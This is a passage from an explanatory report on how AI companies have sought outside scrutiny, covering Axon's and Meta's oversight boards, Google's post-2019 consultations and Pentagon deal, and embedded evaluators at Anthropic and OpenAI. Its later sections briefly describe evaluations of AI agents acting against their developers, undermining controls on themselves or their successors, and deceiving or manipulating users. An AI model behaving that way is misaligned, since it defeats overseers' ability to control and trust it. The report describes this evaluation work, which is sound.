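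Nine people resigned but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who left had not voted against it. This fits the explanation that Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues gave in *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*. They had joined knowing that they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they could not accept that Axon had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Axon's board had a written right to be consulted, which Google's members lacked, but that right still failed because nobody could enforce it.

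The resignations still had an effect. On the day they became public, Smith said Axon was pausing the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Schuett and colleagues list public resignation as one way members without legal power can put pressure on a company. However, members who resign give up whatever influence they had.

Axon later bought a military drone maker and replaced the board with an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which also only advises. In December 2025 it began a trial of face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada, six years after accepting the old board's advice against the technology. Friedman told the Associated Press he was concerned that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product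 launch. Axon (2025) wrote that it was proceeding with "insights" from its new council, but did not say whether the council approved. The trial was still under way in April 2026, when a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

Axon's history counts against the strong form of Greenfield's view. Axon held back a product for several years after its advisory board told it to, although concerns about the technology's accuracy may have made the advice easier to accept. But Axon remained free to reverse the decision, and by the time it did, most of the people who had given the advice were gone.

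### Meta: binding decisions and a trust

Meta's Oversight Board has the authority that Google's council lacked, but only within a narrow field. People can appeal to the board over content on Facebook, Instagram or Threads once they have used up Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. According to the Oversight Board (2024), its rulings bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because it found that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

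Each of these rulings concerns specific existing content, and the remedy is usually clear. The rulings do not determine whether Meta may launch a product. Meta's board can only make recommendations on general policy, the kind of question Google planned to put to its council. So it offers no precedent for the veto over projects that Gregory wanted.

Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, an arrangement that resembles Piper's proposal. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board issued more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and that Meta implemented about 75 per cent. The board's website puts the number at more than 250, with 60 per cent implemented or in progress. Both sets of figures suggest that a company will often act on advice it has to answer in public, but they don't measure how many of the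 changes Meta would have made anyway or how much they cost it.

Meta's Oversight Board is also much harder to close, because Meta funds it through a trust and cannot take the money back. The board lists contributions of $130 million, announced in 2019, and a further $150 million. If Google had funded its council this way, it could not have ended the arrangement so quickly, and the trustees would have had to deal with the dispute over James.

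But Meta can stop adding money. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited people who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, had told members that it might end it after 2028, and was referring fewer cases. In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the board's work through 2028 and keep responding publicly to its recommendations. This is compatible with Platformer's account, since Carozza promised nothing beyond 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new money at $13 million, compared with at least $30 million a year under a commitment made in 2024. The board has continued to comment publicly on Meta. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement on protecting elections, prompted partly by Meta's handling of an Instagram account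 called "No Kings".

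## How have Google and other AI companies sought outside scrutiny since?

When Google closed the council, it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". It continued to hold workshops and roundtables, and it paid a non-profit to assess one face recognition product. It does not appear to have appointed a comparable council since. Its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI have recently gone further by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

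### What Google did instead

In its progress report later in 2019, Google explained the failure more fully than it had in April. It wrote that it "had not done enough consultation on the types of expertise needed", on the council's role, or on how it would take the members' views into account. Irina Raicu and others had made much the same complaints. But Google still did not mention James or the employees' letter, and it said it had "considered" the council, although it had named eight members and planned four meetings.

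The same report placed the council within a much larger programme of consultation. Over the year, Google had taken part in more than 100 workshops, roundtables, conferences and similar events, involving thousands of people. It had held confidential roundtables in ten countries, from Costa Rica to Japan, where advocacy groups, businesses, think tanks and officials commented on early versions of the AI Principles. Because Google published the principles in June 2018, those sessions must have come before the council and can't count as a replacement for it. Google also listed academic tutorials, sponsorships and grants, which barely count as scrutiny. It did not report what participants had recommended at any of these events, or what it had changed as a result.

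Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary of the company's internal reviews, mentions outside advisers only in the final stage, when reviewers propose adjustments, and then only "if necessary". The reviewers apply earlier decisions as precedents and consult Google's own experts on subjects such as privacy and security. Then they, or senior executives in the hardest cases, decide whether Google should go ahead.

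If Google follows that order, an outside adviser can influence how it builds a product but not whether it builds one. But Google notes that each review is different, and in at least one case it brought in outsiders earlier.

### Face recognition after the council

Google had planned to have the council test a draft policy on face recognition. Google later published its approach, which it cites as one precedent for its reviewers, so the policy could affect many later decisions. Google does not say in the summary whether outsiders tested this policy first, and it is unclear whether it grew out of the draft that Joanna Bryson expected to see.

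There is a much better record for one product, the celebrity recognition API that Google launched in October 2019. It lets media companies find famous people in their video using a database of licensed images. Google commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) while the tool was still in development, as Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee wrote in *Google's Human Rights by Design*. Google paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control, according to the published summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019).

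BSR warned that because "celebrity" has no agreed definition, a database might include children or people who had never consented. It also pointed out that famous people can be vulnerable to large-scale harassment, and that governments might ask media companies to remove footage of politically active celebrities once they knew the companies could find it.

Google said it intended to adopt several of BSR's recommendations:

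- The database would include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public attention, and they could ask Google to remove them.
- Customers could use the tool only on professionally filmed media that they owned or had adequate consent to use.
- Google would sell it only to approved customers in entertainment, media or sport, with its own staff overseeing the approvals.

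BSR also wanted regular discussions with customers about how they were using the tool, because Google had little means of checking. The summary includes no commitment from Google to hold them. BSR also did not review the tool's performance data, which Google left to a separate process. This omission is significant because the employees who protested in 2019 had complained that AI systems worked badly for particular groups, and BSR warned that a tool like this might recognise people of some races more accurately than others.

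Google Cloud wrote at the launch that BSR's input "played an essential role" in shaping what the tool could do, and the commitments make that believable. BSR worked with the product team throughout the assessment, so it probably had more effect on this product than the council could have had in a day's discussion. But it advised on a narrow tool that Google had already decided to develop, and Google chose both the assessor and the subject. Google also chose both for a later voluntary civil rights audit by the law firm Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr, which it described in a passage quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025* (2025).

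### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google revised the AI Principles and removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It promised instead to use due diligence to keep its work in line with what users want, its responsibilities to society, and generally recognised standards of human rights and international law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That may be too strong, but the revision does make Google harder to hold to account, because it is much harder for an outsider to check whether the company was diligent than whether it had signed a contract to build a weapon.

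In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who said about 1,000 had signed by early May. Thousands had signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Google kept the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

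Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, also read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

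Some staff left, including a Google director who resigned in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same month, raised the objection most relevant to outside scrutiny. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts under a consistent process, which includes its AI Principles, and that employees can raise concerns safely. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, includes both statements. Both can be true, since a company can review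 a contract carefully and still be unable to see what the customer does afterwards.

### Why staff had less influence in 2026

Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Project Maven, gave Fortune several reasons. She said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry, and technology workers had never been well organised because companies had treated them well. She also said Google had learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. An employee's post on such a network had started the Maven protest. The anonymous DeepMind researcher added that AI was reducing the need for staff, and that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter because Google had never clearly told them about the deal.

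These reasons may help explain why fewer people signed, though they come from opponents of the agreement and nobody has measured their effect. Google also had stronger reasons to resist than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, Nolan reports, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. The comparison with ATEAC also needs some care, because in 2019 the employees were objecting to an unpaid advisory group that Google could close without losing much.

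### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies still form advisory councils, such as the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which OpenAI set up in October 2025. But the main development of 2026 was the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company.

In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Google had announced no comparable access for the members of ATEAC.

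In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluator, argued for going further. Outsiders had often tested a model only shortly before its public release. By then the company might have been using it internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks could arise during that use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the finished model does not reveal these risks. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound.

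In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on its competitors to do the same. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic has no veto over them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

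In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible for this subject. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the central evidence.

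OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Two of the projects give an idea of the scale:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain publicly the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.
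- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised the choice of evaluators and hoped that OpenAI would use the pilot as a step toward fuller access.

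### Are the evaluators independent?

Before Anthropic had published its terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check on the company. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

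Anthropic's later terms partly address this by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and by letting METR publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. But neither term covers friendships, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but its first projects will end within weeks or months unless it renews them.

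Governments may make outside scrutiny harder to avoid. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law of its kind.

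### How the new arrangements compare with ATEAC

| | ATEAC | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None announced beyond four meetings | Workspace and internal tools | On-site work on agreed subjects |
| Independence | Google chose the members, who were unpaid | Non-profit with no equity in Anthropic, but some social ties to AI companies | Rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods |
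| Publication | Google planned a report on the discussions | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Power to stop a product | None | None announced | None announced |

Publication by outside evaluators has changed more than their power over AI companies' decisions. METR and Apollo can tell the public when a company has limited their work, which gives the company a reason to limit it less. But the company can still release a model that the evaluators consider dangerous.

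The evaluators also have a different job from the council's. They can find out whether a model deceives its users or whether a company's monitoring works, which requires access and technical skill. Google wanted its council to advise on questions that involve disagreements about values as well as facts, such as when anyone should use face recognition. More access would not have settled whether James belonged in that discussion. The new arrangements also don't include the people Joy Buolamwini wanted companies to consult, who have direct experience of the harm a product might do.
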